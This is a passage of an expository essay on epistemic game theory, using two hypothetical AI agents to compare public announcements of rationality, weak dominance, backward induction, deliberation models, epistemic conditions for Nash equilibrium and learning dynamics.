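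Now suppose M gives A a payoff of 2 in both columns. M is not the best reply to left, where T gives 3, or to right, where B gives 3, so announcing strong rationality deletes it. Yet if A thinks left and right are equally likely, it expects 2 from M and only 1.5 from T or B. M is the best choice whenever p is between one third and two thirds. If A chooses M for this reason, it cannot truthfully say that it is strongly rational. If A says that it is rational in the ordinary sense and E takes this to mean strongly rational, E will rule out M even though A has chosen it.

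Weak rationality can thus keep too many strategies and strong rationality can delete too many, but together they bound the set that survives when players have probabilistic beliefs. That set includes every survivor of strong rationality, because a best reply to one definite action is also a best reply to the belief that gives that action probability 1. It contains only survivors of weak rationality, because a best reply to any belief is never strictly dominated. In the running example, both announcements leave only (d, a), so adding probabilities would not change the result.

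One can also repair the two statements. In weak rationality, "every alternative" should include mixtures, such as the coin toss between T and B. In strong rationality, the agent should say that its action is best under some assignment of probabilities to the other agent's actions. Announcing either repaired statement eliminates M when its payoff is 1 and keeps it when its payoff is 2.

Van Benthem cites a result of Pearce's that explains this agreement. Once the models include mixed strategies, eliminating dominated strategies leaves the same strategies as eliminating those that are never best replies. Van Benthem guesses that the order of "for every alternative" and "considers possible" stops mattering in a rich enough model. The minimax theorem confirms this for two players with finitely many actions. If each mixture fails to beat M against at least one of E's actions, then there is a single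 belief about E under which no mixture beats M.

If the agents can randomize their own choices, a mixture can be a mistake even when each action in it is reasonable. Echenique and Friedenberg give an example in which, after one round of elimination, A's first row pays 4 and 0 against E's two remaining columns, its second row pays 0 and 4, and its third row pays 2.1 against both. Each row is the best choice for some belief. But an even mixture of the first two rows pays 2 on average against either column, so the third row is always better than the mixture. Someone who sees A play the first row cannot tell whether A chose it outright or made the mistake of flipping a coin between the first two. In games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, though, if eliminating bad actions ends after a given number of rounds, eliminating bad mixtures takes at most one more.

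### Speaking in turn

The order of speaking does not change the limit of strong rationality, but it can change the number of posts needed to reach it. If E speaks first in the running example, each post deletes one column or row, so four posts are enough. The simultaneous version took eight posts over four rounds. If A speaks first, its opening post deletes nothing, so the total is five.

The limit is the same whether the agents post in turn or simultaneously. When they take turns, A replies to a model that E's post has already reduced, so one post from each agent deletes at least as much as one simultaneous round. The two posts delete no more than two simultaneous rounds, because A has heard E's first post by the second round. So neither conversation can stop at a larger model than the other.

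In the muddy children puzzle, the order of the announcements matters. Van Benthem attributes this to the negation in "I don't know", which he says introduces statements about what a child knows when one combines successive announcements.

A slightly different explanation seems better. "I don't know whether I am dirty" means only that the child considers both possible, so it is an existential statement, like strong rationality. If the children could all keep saying it, every order of announcements would end with the same empty model. But they are answering a question, and once the second child has heard the first, she has to answer that she knows. The first child learns less from this new statement than she would have from simultaneous answers. The same could happen with the agents if they reported whatever they currently thought of their choices instead of repeating one agreed sentence.

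### Weakly dominated strategies

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. The theory that works for strict dominance breaks down for weak dominance, even though avoiding weakly dominated strategies seems like a modest extra demand on a rational player. Many games need this extra assumption, including the guessing game, in which everyone tries to name two thirds of the average guess.

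Suppose A and E can each play safe or take a risk. Both get 0 if both take the risk, and both get 1 otherwise. Playing safe weakly dominates taking the risk, because it gives an agent the same payoff if the other plays safe and a higher one if the other takes the risk. If both agents announce at the same time that they have not chosen a weakly dominated action, only the world in which both play safe remains.

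If A announces first, the announcement deletes the worlds in which A takes the risk. E now gets 1 whatever it does, so taking the risk is no longer weakly dominated for E. E can therefore truthfully make the same announcement after either choice, and two worlds remain. If E announces first, A is left free to choose either action. Removing weakly dominated strategies directly gives the same three results, depending on whether one removes A's risky action first, E's first, or both at once.

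Eliminating possibilities can make a weakly dominated action acceptable again. A strictly dominated action stays strictly dominated when worlds disappear, which is why the announcements settled on one limit regardless of who spoke first. With weak dominance, A avoids the risk because E might take it too, and A loses that reason once A knows that E won't.

Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, proved that common knowledge of admissibility, meaning that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, is not equivalent to the iterated elimination of such strategies. The safe-or-risky game shows how the two can differ. In a model with two worlds, E plays safe in both, while A plays safe in one and takes the risk in the other. A knows that E is playing safe, so no other action would give A a higher payoff than taking the risk. E does not know what A has done and is right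 to play safe. In both worlds, neither agent's action is weakly dominated relative to its knowledge, and this is common knowledge. Yet iterated elimination can remove both agents' risky actions in the first round, including the one A takes here.

Common knowledge of admissibility still excludes the outcome in which both take the risk. Whatever an agent knows is true, so in that outcome A would have to consider it possible that E takes the risk, and then playing safe would be better. Samet's *Weakly Dominated Strategies* shows that what such common knowledge implies in general is given by another iterated procedure, which eliminates what he calls weak-dominance bases. For strict dominance, the corresponding procedure is equivalent to ordinary elimination, so the gap appears only when ties matter.

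To avoid a weakly dominated action reliably, a player must give every action of the others some positive probability, but to be certain that the others are rational, it must give some of those actions zero probability. One attempt to keep the original idea despite this conflict, *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008), replaces certainty with "assumption". Each player has an ordered list of beliefs, in which the first matters most and the later ones break ties. A can then treat E's taking the risk as infinitely less likely than E's playing safe without ruling it out. Even so, rationality and common assumption of rationality lead to a separate solution concept, called self-admissible sets.

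Apt and Zvesper called this the only known approach to the foundations of weak dominance. Their own analysis of common belief could not deal with it, but their public announcements can. If all players repeatedly announce together that none of their original strategies weakly dominates the one they have chosen, the limit matches the corresponding elimination, because worlds removed by an announcement never return. In the safe-or-risky game, this leaves both agents playing safe. A's reason for playing safe no longer holds, since A would now lose nothing by taking the risk, but the worlds where A takes it have already been removed.

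### Games played in turns

In many interactions, agents take turns. One makes an offer, for example, and the other sees it and answers. Game theorists usually solve finite games of this kind by backward induction. They work out what a rational player would do at the last decision, then take that choice as given when they analyze the decision before it, repeating this back to the first decision.

Van Benthem applies his method to a short version of the Centipede game. A moves first, then E, then A again, and each turn is a choice between stopping the game and going on. If A stops at once, A gets 1 and E gets 0. If E stops, A gets 0 and E gets 2. If A stops at its second turn, A gets 3 and E gets 1. If nobody stops, A gets 2 and E gets 3.

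The possible worlds are now the four complete ways in which the game could go. The agents announce that nobody, at any turn, chooses a move if everything that could follow it is worse for that player than everything that could follow some other move. The announcement removes one world in each round:

| Round | World deleted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody stops | A would get 2 at the end, when stopping pays 3 |
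| 2 | A stops at its second turn | E would get 1, when stopping earlier pays 2 |
| 3 | E stops | A would get 0, when stopping at once pays 1 |

The only world left is the one in which A stops at once, with a payoff of 1 for A and 0 for E. Both would have done better by reaching A's second turn, whatever A did there. Van Benthem states that repeating this announcement on any finite game tree leads exactly to the backward induction solution.

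The wording also matters, particularly when players are indifferent between outcomes. In *Game Solution, Epistemic Dynamics and Fixed-Point Logics*, van Benthem and Gheerbrant (2010) describe a game in which A goes left or right, and then E, who does not care about the outcome, decides whether A gets 1 or 4 (after left) or 2 or 3 (after right). By the standard in the Centipede announcement, both moves are acceptable, because neither guarantees A more than the best it could get from the other. If A instead compares the worst outcome of each move, it has to go right. This second rule assumes that A should prepare for E to choose the worse outcome for A, which nothing in the payoffs implies.

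A different announcement can even reverse the solution. Van Benthem considers a cooperative statement that nobody chooses a move if another move allows some outcome that is better for both players than every possible outcome of the chosen move. In the Centipede game, this first rules out A stopping at once and then E stopping, so the game always reaches A's second turn, where A can still either take 3 or go on and accept 2. Van Benthem suggests adding a promise to repay favours, under which A would go on to repay E for taking a risk. Both agents would gain from these announcements, but only if E had a reason to believe the promise, because A would be better off breaking it.

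### When a player makes a surprising move

The ordinary announcement of rationality has its own problem in games played in turns. After the announcements, A and E both know that A will stop immediately. If A goes on instead, E has to decide what to do in a situation that the announcements removed from the model.

E's reason for stopping was that A, being rational, would take 3 at the end and leave E with 1. But a rational A was not supposed to go on at the earlier move. If E gives up the assumption that A is rational, A's reason for stopping also fails, since it depended on what E would do after such a move. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant discuss this as the paradox of backward induction, but note that many authors doubt it is a real paradox.

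They list several ways E might explain A's surprising move. A may have made a mistake and will be rational again from now on. A may be inviting E to go on, with a reward to follow. Or A may be an automaton that tends to go on whatever happens. E's best move depends on which explanation it believes. If E thinks that A will go on at its second turn with probability r, E expects 1 + 2r from going on and gets 2 from stopping, so it should go on if r is above one half. A may have anticipated this. If A believed that E would go on with a probability above one third, A expected more from going on than the 1 it could have had by stopping, so its surprising move was rational.

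Van Benthem and Gheerbrant's paper also contains a weaker version of the announcements, in which each announcement of rationality makes some worlds less plausible than others instead of deleting them. In the Centipede game, the first round makes A's stopping at its second turn more plausible than its going on. The second round makes E's stopping more plausible than either of these, and the third makes A's stopping at once the most plausible of all. All four worlds remain in the model, ranked in this order. If A then goes on, E discards only the most plausible world and still believes, based on the other three, that A would take the 3 if it had the chance. So E stops. The agents end up with common belief in rationality, whereas the original announcements gave them common knowledge.

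Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper proposed a repair along these lines in 2009. They count a player as rational at a given point in the game if it chooses well from then on, whatever it has done before. E can therefore see a player make an irrational move and consistently expect it to be rational afterwards. They call a belief stable if a player would keep it whatever moves the player saw. They proved that players follow backward induction if they are rational in this sense and have common knowledge that all of them stably believe in one another's rationality.

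This removes the contradiction by assuming an answer to E's question, since E must treat A's surprising move as no evidence about A's next one. That would be reasonable if A's mistakes were isolated slips, such as garbled messages. It is much less reasonable if A is a program that has misread the payoffs or has a general tendency to go on, because the same program will make the last move. The assumption also excludes the possibility that A went on deliberately, to see whether E would cooperate.

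Van Benthem and Gheerbrant would prefer models that specify the types of player and how each type revises its beliefs after a surprise. Two agents that have only told each other they are rational have not settled this. Before playing the Centipede game, A and E would also have to agree on what E should conclude if A continued.

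## The objection that announcing only unfolds what was assumed

A and E started the running example with no knowledge of each other's rationality and ended with common knowledge of it. A sceptic can reply that the logician had already built this knowledge into the rules of the conversation. On this view, the announcements describe how players reason from common knowledge of rationality but do not explain how they acquire it.

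Some of the people who developed the construction support this reading. Van Benthem mainly has in mind a "virtual conversation in the head of individual players", which takes place in "reflection time", whereas the muddy children answer in real time. The players in Apt and Zvesper do hear each other, but they are following a protocol "from which they cannot deviate". In *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, Pacuit finds the word "announcement" misleading because he is not modelling communication before play.

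### A conversation in one player's head

Suppose A imagines the whole exchange, starting with E posting that E is weakly rational, and deletes column c in response. Since E has not actually posted anything, A is justified in deleting the column only if it already took E to be rational. Each further round requires one more level of knowledge, so the imagined exchange has the same premises as Binmore's original account of the elimination.

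One of the laws of van Benthem's logic shows what a real announcement would add. Write [P!]φ for "after a truthful announcement of P, φ holds" and $K_A$ for "A knows that". Then

$$[P!]K_A\varphi \ \leftrightarrow\ \big(P \rightarrow K_A[P!]\varphi\big)$$

In words, if P is true, A knows φ after the announcement exactly when A already knew that φ would hold after it. Let P be "E is weakly rational" and φ be "E has not chosen c". Before anyone posted, A could see from the payoff table that φ would hold if someone truthfully announced P, so A only needed to learn that P was true. A can learn this from a real post by E but not from an imagined one, because A could imagine the same post even if E had chosen c.

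The idea of reflection time also conflicts with the logical omniscience of agents in epistemic models, who know every logical consequence of what they know. An omniscient agent that knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win, so it has nothing left to work out by reflecting. The rounds therefore can't represent A gradually drawing conclusions from what it knows. Each round has to add a new premise, and in a virtual conversation only A can provide it.

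### What must already be common knowledge

Real posts can tell A something new, but only against a background that A and E already share. In the running example, the part from E's first post to the point where E deletes row f depends on five assumptions.

A must know which strategies E has. A deletes column c because column a gives E a higher payoff in every row. If E's company had disabled a, E would be choosing between b and c, which both give it 0 in row e, so it could choose c and still truthfully say that it was weakly rational. A can't rule out c unless it is sure that E can choose a.

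The payoffs matter in the same way. If E got 2 instead of 0 at (f, c), column c would do better than a in row f, and nothing would strictly dominate c. A also needs to do more than know the true table. If E suspects that A has the altered table in mind, E can't tell whether A has ruled out c. As far as E knows, A might still have a reason to play f, so E can't delete that row when A posts again.

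The third assumption is that posts are true. If E is just as likely to post the same sentence when it has chosen c as when it hasn't, the post gives A no information about that choice, and A should not change the probability it gives c. How informative the posts of actual AI agents are is an empirical question.

Both agents must also receive every post and know that the other has received it. Suppose A reads E's post, drops f and posts that it is weakly rational, but E isn't sure that A saw E's post. If A had missed it, A could have posted the same thing while keeping f, because f is weakly rational in the full table. So E has to keep row f.

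Finally, the agents must draw the right conclusions. Suppose A has chosen f, reads E's post and believes it, but never compares columns a and c. It still considers c possible, so it sincerely posts that it is weakly rational. E assumes that A has made the comparison and deletes row f, which contains the actual world. E is now certain of something false, although neither agent lied. (How many such steps AI agents carry out is also an empirical question.)

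In *Playing with Information*, Zvesper (2010) separates this last assumption from the others. For a similar three-by-three game, he first assumes that one player believes the other is rational. He then also assumes that she can draw inferences, meaning that if she believes A, and B follows from A everywhere in the model, she also believes B. A model of the game can easily leave out the first assumption, but the standard models of knowledge always include the second.

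Zvesper also holds that if the players of a one-shot game can communicate, the communication should be part of the game. That would make a big difference for A and E. E gets 3 at (d, a) but 4 at (f, b), and A will choose f if it thinks E is likely enough to choose c. E would therefore gain by convincing A that E is irrational and then playing b. If E could decide what to post, it would have a motive not to say that it is rational, but under Apt and Zvesper's protocol E doesn't make that decision.

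All of this background has to be common knowledge, and A and E can't create all of it by posting more. They could post the payoff table, if they already trusted the channel and each other. But if E posts that all its posts are true, A learns nothing unless it already believes E's posts.

### Deliberation by gradual adjustment

Pacuit compares the announcements with two other accounts of how players might deliberate their way to a solution. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, players change their minds gradually. Each has a state of indecision, which gives the probability of each strategy it would choose if it stopped deliberating now. From the other player's state of indecision, it calculates what each of its own strategies is worth. It compares these values with the status quo, the expected payoff of its current state, and moves probability towards the strategies that do better. One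 rule for doing this is

$$p'(s) = \frac{k\,p(s) + \mathrm{cov}(s)}{k + \sum_{t}\mathrm{cov}(t)}$$

where cov(s) is the amount by which s beats the status quo, or 0 if it does not, and t runs over all the player's strategies. The larger k is, the smaller the steps.

Pacuit's example is Battle of the Sexes. A starts with probability 0.8 on d and 0.2 on c, while E starts with 0.9 on a and 0.1 on b. A expects 1.8 from c, 0.1 from d and 0.44 from the status quo. E expects 0.2 from a, 1.6 from b and 0.34 from the status quo. If both acted on these figures immediately, they would end up at (c, b) and get nothing. Instead, with k at 50, A raises c from 0.2 to about 0.22, E raises b from 0.1 to about 0.12, and both recalculate. E keeps moving towards b until A's probability of choosing c passes two thirds, when a becomes the better choice for E. They settle on (c, a).

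This is more than announcements of rationality could do, since they left all four worlds of that game in place. But Skyrms also assumes more. The starting probabilities are common knowledge, so A would even have to know how undecided E was at the start. Both players also use the same kind of rule, and each can reproduce the other's calculations. The new probabilities are therefore common knowledge after every round. Under these assumptions, Skyrms shows that if the process stops, it stops at a Nash equilibrium. A sceptic could object that this account, too, produces common knowledge only because it assumes common knowledge at the start.

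### Reasoning from shared standards

The third account comes from Cubitt and Sugden's *Common reasoning in games* (2014). They build on their reconstruction of Lewis and ask what players can work out if they share certain standards of reasoning. They define a reasoning scheme as a set of axioms and rules of inference that include all those of ordinary logic. Anyone who endorses a scheme has reason to believe whatever follows from it.

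Each player has a private scheme, and there is also a scheme of common reason, written R\*. Cubitt and Sugden describe R\* as a subroutine that each player can run alone, so it involves no collective mind. Three conditions connect it to the private schemes:

- Awareness: if p is a theorem of R\*, each player's private scheme has "p is a theorem of R\*" as an axiom.
- Authority: from "p is a theorem of R\*", each private scheme infers p.
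- Attribution: from p, R\* infers that each player has reason to believe p.

Suppose p is a theorem of R\*. By attribution, "E has reason to believe p" is also a theorem of R\*. Applying attribution again gives "A has reason to believe that E has reason to believe p", and the step can be repeated indefinitely. By awareness and authority, each of these sentences is also a theorem of both private schemes, so A and E have reason to believe all of them. Cubitt and Sugden call this iterated reason to believe, and regard it as the closest thing in Lewis's approach to common knowledge in Aumann's sense.

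They bring in rationality by adding two things to R\*. The first is a decision rule for each player that states which strategies are permissible, given a prediction about what the others will do. The second is a rule of inference: if a player has reason to believe a recommendation addressed to it, one can infer in R\* that the player will follow it.

Suppose the standard in the running example is to maximise expected payoff. Column c is never E's best choice, so it follows in R\* that c is impermissible for E. By attribution, E has reason to believe this, and by the added rule, E will not choose c. Given that prediction, f is impermissible for A, then b is impermissible for E, and then e for A. Common reason thus rules out the options in the same order as the announcements and leads to (d, a), without any posts.

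So A and E have common reason to believe in each other's rationality, but only because they both endorse R\*, which already contains the rule that players do what reason recommends. Cubitt and Sugden don't claim to explain how two strangers come to share such a scheme. Their framework allows a public event, such as a post by E, to enter R\* as an axiom. But R\* would also need a rule for inferring from the post that E is rational, and A and E would have to share that rule beforehand.

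Reasoners like these needn't be omniscient, because someone can have reason to believe a theorem without having derived it. This avoids the regress Binmore met when he modelled players as Turing machines, each trying to simulate the others. It also means we can't tell from the theory what A and E will actually conclude.

### Where common reason has no answer

Cubitt and Sugden find that common reason sometimes cannot classify a strategy as either permissible or impermissible. This happens with a standard of caution, which requires each player to give positive probability to all and only the strategies that the others may rationally play.

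One of their examples has the same payoffs as the safe-or-risky game. Two drivers approach from opposite directions on a three-lane road, and each can pull out into the middle lane to overtake. They crash only if both pull out. Staying in is permissible whatever a driver believes. If pulling out were permissible for the first driver, a cautious second driver would have to stay in, and the first could then pull out safely. The same argument works with the drivers reversed, and nothing in the game favours either driver, so common reason leaves pulling out undecided for both.

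In the following three-player game, every answer leads to a contradiction. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel, where each can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. If Tom may eat in the restaurant, Harry may not, so Dick may, and so Tom may not. Starting from the assumption that Tom may not eat there leads, by the same steps, to the conclusion that he may. Cubitt and Sugden show that adding further axioms or rules to R\* would not help, since any system that settled the matter would be inconsistent.

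Static models in Aumann's style cannot leave a strategy undecided. Each strategy is played either in some world of the model or in none, and it is common knowledge which. When Cubitt and Sugden add caution to such models, and assume that players do not expect each other's choices to be correlated, every model of the road game allows exactly one driver to pull out, and the hotel game has no model. They argue that these models assume the players have reasoned their way to a verdict on every strategy, even though such reasoning may not exist.

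Announcements can also rule out more actions than the reasoning supports. In the safe-or-risky game, simultaneous announcements removed the risky action for both agents, but common reason in Cubitt and Sugden's system never rules it out.

Pacuit runs the three accounts on one small game, in which A chooses a row and E a column:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | A 1, E 1 | A 1, E 0 |
| bottom | A 1, E 0 | A 0, E 1 |

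Bottom is weakly dominated. If E rules it out, E will choose left, but then A does as well with bottom as with top. Skyrms's players almost always end up at top and left. Cubitt and Sugden's procedure classifies top as a good choice and leaves the other three strategies undecided. With announcements, the result depends on how the players revise their beliefs. If they can suspend judgement, some sequences never settle. Pacuit concludes that what is rational in a game depends partly on what the players commonly know about the deliberation. He adds that the three accounts describe only how beliefs change during deliberation and are not meant to model practical reasoning.

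### What the announcements do explain

Defenders of the announcements can use these disagreements to reply that if different processes lead to different outcomes, a theorem that starts with common knowledge of rationality omits something important. Cubitt and Sugden themselves complain that Aumann's models do not represent how players reason their way to what they know. Van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy (2011), in *Toward a Theory of Play*, argue that methods for solving games are never neutral, because they contain substantial assumptions about the players. Writing a method as a series of updates makes those assumptions explicit.

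Van Benthem has an example in which the outcome depends on which statement the players repeat:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | A 2, E 3 | A 1, E 0 | A 1, E 1 |
| e | A 0, E 0 | A 4, E 2 | A 1, E 1 |
| f | A 3, E 1 | A 1, E 2 | A 2, E 1 |

No row or column strictly dominates another, so weak rationality is true in all nine worlds and announcing it changes nothing. Strong rationality is false in row d and column c, because neither is ever a best response, so announcing it removes both. A second announcement removes a, which was E's best response only to d. A third removes f, which A cannot justify without a, and only (e, b) is left. Someone who knew only that the players' "rationality" was common knowledge could not tell whether nine outcomes were left or one. The sequence of announcements shows which statement eliminates outcomes, what each repetition removes and why the process stops.

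A sceptic might correctly answer that one can prove a static theorem for each kind of rationality. But such a theorem describes agents who already have the common knowledge. A and E start without it, and E's first post in the running example changes what A knows.

The objection therefore succeeds against the virtual conversation, because an agent that imagines both sides can only draw out what it already believes about the other, however many rounds it imagines. The objection is too strong against real announcements, because two agents with the right background can gain common knowledge of rationality. But the background must also be common knowledge, and it includes part of what people ordinarily mean by rationality. An agent that says it is weakly rational claims only that its action is defensible given what it considers possible. The model assumes that the agent has correctly worked out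 what is possible.

If the posts are real, A and E could make up for some of this by reporting their steps. After the first round, A could post that it has ruled out column c, and E would no longer have to assume that A had made the inference. The agents would have to drop van Benthem's ban on naming particular actions, but that matters little to two companies that want their agents to reach a good outcome. E would still need a reason to believe A's report, and each agent would still need to know that the other had received the posts.

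## The view that common knowledge of rationality is not needed

The companies behind A and E want common knowledge of rationality only because it would lead their agents to (d, a). Some game theorists argue that agents can reach (d, a) without it, either by knowing something else about each other or by learning from experience.

### Knowing what the other player expects

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, ask how little players need to know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. They first observe that it is enough for all players to be rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others have chosen. Each choice is then optimal given the others, so the choices form an equilibrium even if no player knows that anyone else is rational.

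They illustrate this with a game in which Rowena and Colin each get 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and nothing otherwise. In one state of the model, each is certain that the other will choose D, so both rationally choose D. But Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is a type who chooses D irrationally. This type thinks she is equally likely to choose C or D, so he expects 1 from C and only 1/2 from D. The two players are therefore in equilibrium even though Rowena is far from certain that Colin is rational.

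Agents that act at the same time will rarely know each other's choices. The main results therefore use conjectures, the probabilities that each player gives to the others' actions. Rational players again maximise their expected payoff, and a player knows whatever it gives probability 1. (Common p-belief, which asks only for probability at least p at every level, is weaker.) For two players, the theorem is:

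> If both players know the game, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

Knowing the game here means knowing both players' payoffs. The theorem's proof begins with E, who knows that A is rational and knows A's payoffs and conjecture. Any action of A's to which E gives positive probability must therefore be optimal for A given A's conjecture. The same is true with the players reversed, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best replies to the other. This makes the pair of conjectures a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

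In the running example, these assumptions lead to (d, a) as follows:

1. A knows that E is rational, so A gives c probability 0.
2. E knows A's conjecture, and f is not optimal for A if c has probability 0. E therefore gives f probability 0.
3. A knows E's conjecture, and b is not optimal for E if f has probability 0. A therefore gives b probability 0 and is certain of a.
4. E knows that A is certain of a, so E is certain of d.

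When the agents had only their own reasoning, the last step of the elimination required A to know that E knows that A knows that E is rational. Here, the most any step requires is that one agent knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational. But the theorem does require each agent to know that the other is rational, since both being rational would not be enough.

Conjectures in equilibrium do not guarantee a good outcome. In Battle of the Sexes, E may think that A will choose c with probability 2/3, while A thinks that E will choose b with probability 2/3. Each then expects a payoff of 2/3 from either action, so they can easily choose different actions.

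With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger assumptions, but still not common knowledge of rationality. Everyone must still know the game and know that all the players are rational, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Then everyone agrees about what each player will do, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

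One of their examples shows why knowing each other's conjectures is not enough to put players in equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A third player can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium, the two coins are independent and each is equally likely to show heads or tails, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player should refuse it. In the example, the third player still believes each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but also believes they match with probability 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25. All three players know one another's conjectures, and their rationality is even common knowledge, yet they are not in equilibrium. Similar examples exist for any finite number of levels of knowledge about the conjectures.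 According to *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026), several later papers nevertheless obtain the same results from weaker assumptions about common knowledge.

Strangers seem unlikely to know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger grant that even knowing what others will do is a strong assumption, and give the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows those statistics, so she knows what he expects her to do. Likewise, A and E might both have read a published record of how agents of their kind play this game. Without such shared information, an agent is more likely to know that the other is rational than to know the exact probabilities in the other's conjecture.

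If A and E posted their conjectures and believed each other, they would need common knowledge of rationality for a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger cite a 1989 result by Brandenburger and Dekel that if two players have common knowledge of the payoffs and of their conjectures, their rationality is common knowledge exactly when the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. A and E already have common knowledge of the payoffs, so they can do without common knowledge of rationality only if their conjectures are known but not public.

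### Actions that remain plausible

A more recent argument does not require the players to know each other's conjectures. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, consider rules that say which actions are plausible, both in the whole game and in every smaller game that one can make by removing actions. Write P(S, T) for the plausible actions when A can choose from the set S and E from the set T. Their main condition, inheritance, is

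$$P(S,T)\subseteq (S',T') \quad\text{implies}\quad P(S,T)\subseteq P(S',T')$$

where S′ and T′ are parts of S and T. In words, if one removes only implausible actions, every plausible action remains plausible.

They also require, for each player separately, that a plausible action is never strictly dominated in the game being judged, even by a mixed strategy. In the running example, column c is strictly dominated, so it is implausible. By inheritance, any action that is plausible in the full table must still be plausible once c is removed. Row f is strictly dominated in the smaller table, so it isn't plausible there and therefore isn't plausible in the full table either. The same argument then rules out b and finally e.

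Brandl and Brandt prove that the rationalizable actions meet both conditions, and that any other solution that meets them selects only rationalizable actions. The proof repeats the argument just given. If all the plausible actions have survived the rounds of elimination so far, inheritance makes them plausible in the game that remains, so none of them is dominated there and they all survive the next round. Bernheim and Pearce derived the same restriction by assuming common knowledge of rationality, where Brandl and Brandt assume inheritance instead.

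Inheritance is a substantial assumption, and some ways of judging plausibility violate it. Suppose each agent treats all the other's available actions as equally likely. On average, A gets 5/3 from d or e and 1 from f, while E gets 2 from a or b and 1/3 from c. The plausible actions are therefore d and e for A and a and b for E. Once the implausible actions f and c are removed, E gets 2.5 on average from a and only 1 from b, so b is no longer plausible. This violates inheritance, because b was plausible only because A could play f, which was itself implausible.

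An E that doubts A's rationality might well reason like this without being irrational. Inheritance rules out such reasoning regardless of what E knows about A. Brandl and Brandt say that the players must mutually understand that their judgements of plausibility obey Inheritance. This is a shared rule of reasoning, much like those Cubitt and Sugden include in common reason, and two strangers would still need some reason to think they share it.

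The argument leads to Nash equilibrium if the rationality condition is strengthened to require that all of a player's plausible actions be best replies to the same belief. Under the earlier condition, each action could be a best reply to a different belief. Let S′ and T′ be the sets of plausible actions of A and E in a two-player game.

If we remove only E's implausible actions, then by inheritance everything in S′ is still plausible, so there is a single belief q about E, confined to T′, to which every action in S′ is a best reply. If we instead remove only A's implausible actions from the full game, then by the same argument there is a single belief p about A, confined to S′, to which every action in T′ is a best reply. If we treat p and q as mixed strategies, each uses only best replies to the other, so they are a Nash equilibrium.

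The last step works only for two players, because a belief about what a single opponent will do has the same form as a mixed strategy for that opponent. With three players, A and E might have different beliefs about the third player, or A might think that the other two will act in a correlated way. Aumann and Brandenburger needed common knowledge of conjectures and a common prior to rule out these possibilities.

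Even with two players, there may be several solutions or none. If both players get 2 for coordinating one way and 1 for coordinating another, the game has three equilibria, each of which gives a solution, and Brandl and Brandt leave the choice to convention. They also describe a game with four rows and three columns that has no solution. Elimination leads to row 1 and column 1 if the fourth row is removed, and to row 2 and column 2 if the third is removed instead. By inheritance, columns 1 and 2 must both be plausible when only rows 1 and 2 remain, but a mixture of them is then strictly worse than column 3. Almost all zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, avoid both problems, and the two conditions pick out exactly the actions used in the unique equilibrium.

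### Learning from experience

Agents that meet many times may not need any view of each other's reasoning. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) calls learning adaptive if players eventually stop choosing strategies that the others' recent play doesn't justify. Roughly, a strategy is justified if no alternative would have done better against everything in the range of the others' recent play. Under adaptive learning, each round of elimination corresponds to a period of time instead of a level of knowledge. Once E has stopped playing c, A eventually has no recent experience that would justify f.

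They prove that play ends up within the bounds set by elimination in games where raising one's own action becomes more worthwhile as others raise theirs, as in many models of price competition. *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* (1991) extends the approach to general games. The players need not know their rivals' payoffs, or even how many rivals they have. They can try different strategies and keep the one that does best on average.

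Fictitious play is a simple adaptive rule in which an agent counts the other's past actions and chooses the best reply to their frequencies. Suppose A and E play the running example repeatedly. For the first ten rounds, A plays f and E plays c. Both then adopt fictitious play, and keep their current action if there is a tie.

| Rounds | A plays | E plays | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | f | c | E sees that b is the best reply to f |
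| 11–14 | f | b | After four rounds of b, e beats f against A's record of E |
| 15–36 | e | b | After 22 rounds of e, a beats b against E's record of A |
| 37–63 | e | a | After 27 rounds of a, d beats e against A's record of E |
| 64 onwards | d | a | Nothing |

The agents drop c, f, b and e in the same order as in the elimination, though neither ever considers whether the other is rational. In fictitious play, A needs to know only its own payoffs and what E did. But A does poorly while it learns, getting nothing at (e, a) in rounds 37 to 63.

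Much of the theory of learning algorithms uses a different standard, regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is the difference between what it could have earned by always playing its best single action and what it did earn:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(s)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the action it played in round t and $u_t(s)$ is what action s would have paid in that round. A no-regret algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero.

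That is not enough to rule out dominated strategies. Suppose A and E each choose left or right and get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each can also choose a worse version of either action, which always pays 0.1 less. If they alternate together between worse-left and worse-right, each earns 0.9 per round. Playing any one action every round would have earned at most 0.5 on average, so they have no regret, even though they play a strictly dominated action every time. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs no-regret algorithms that converge to playing only strictly dominated strategies.

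A stricter standard is that an agent have no swap regret, meaning it could not have earned more by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Here, replacing worse-left with left would always have earned 0.1 more. If both agents have no swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which contains no strategy that iterated elimination would remove.

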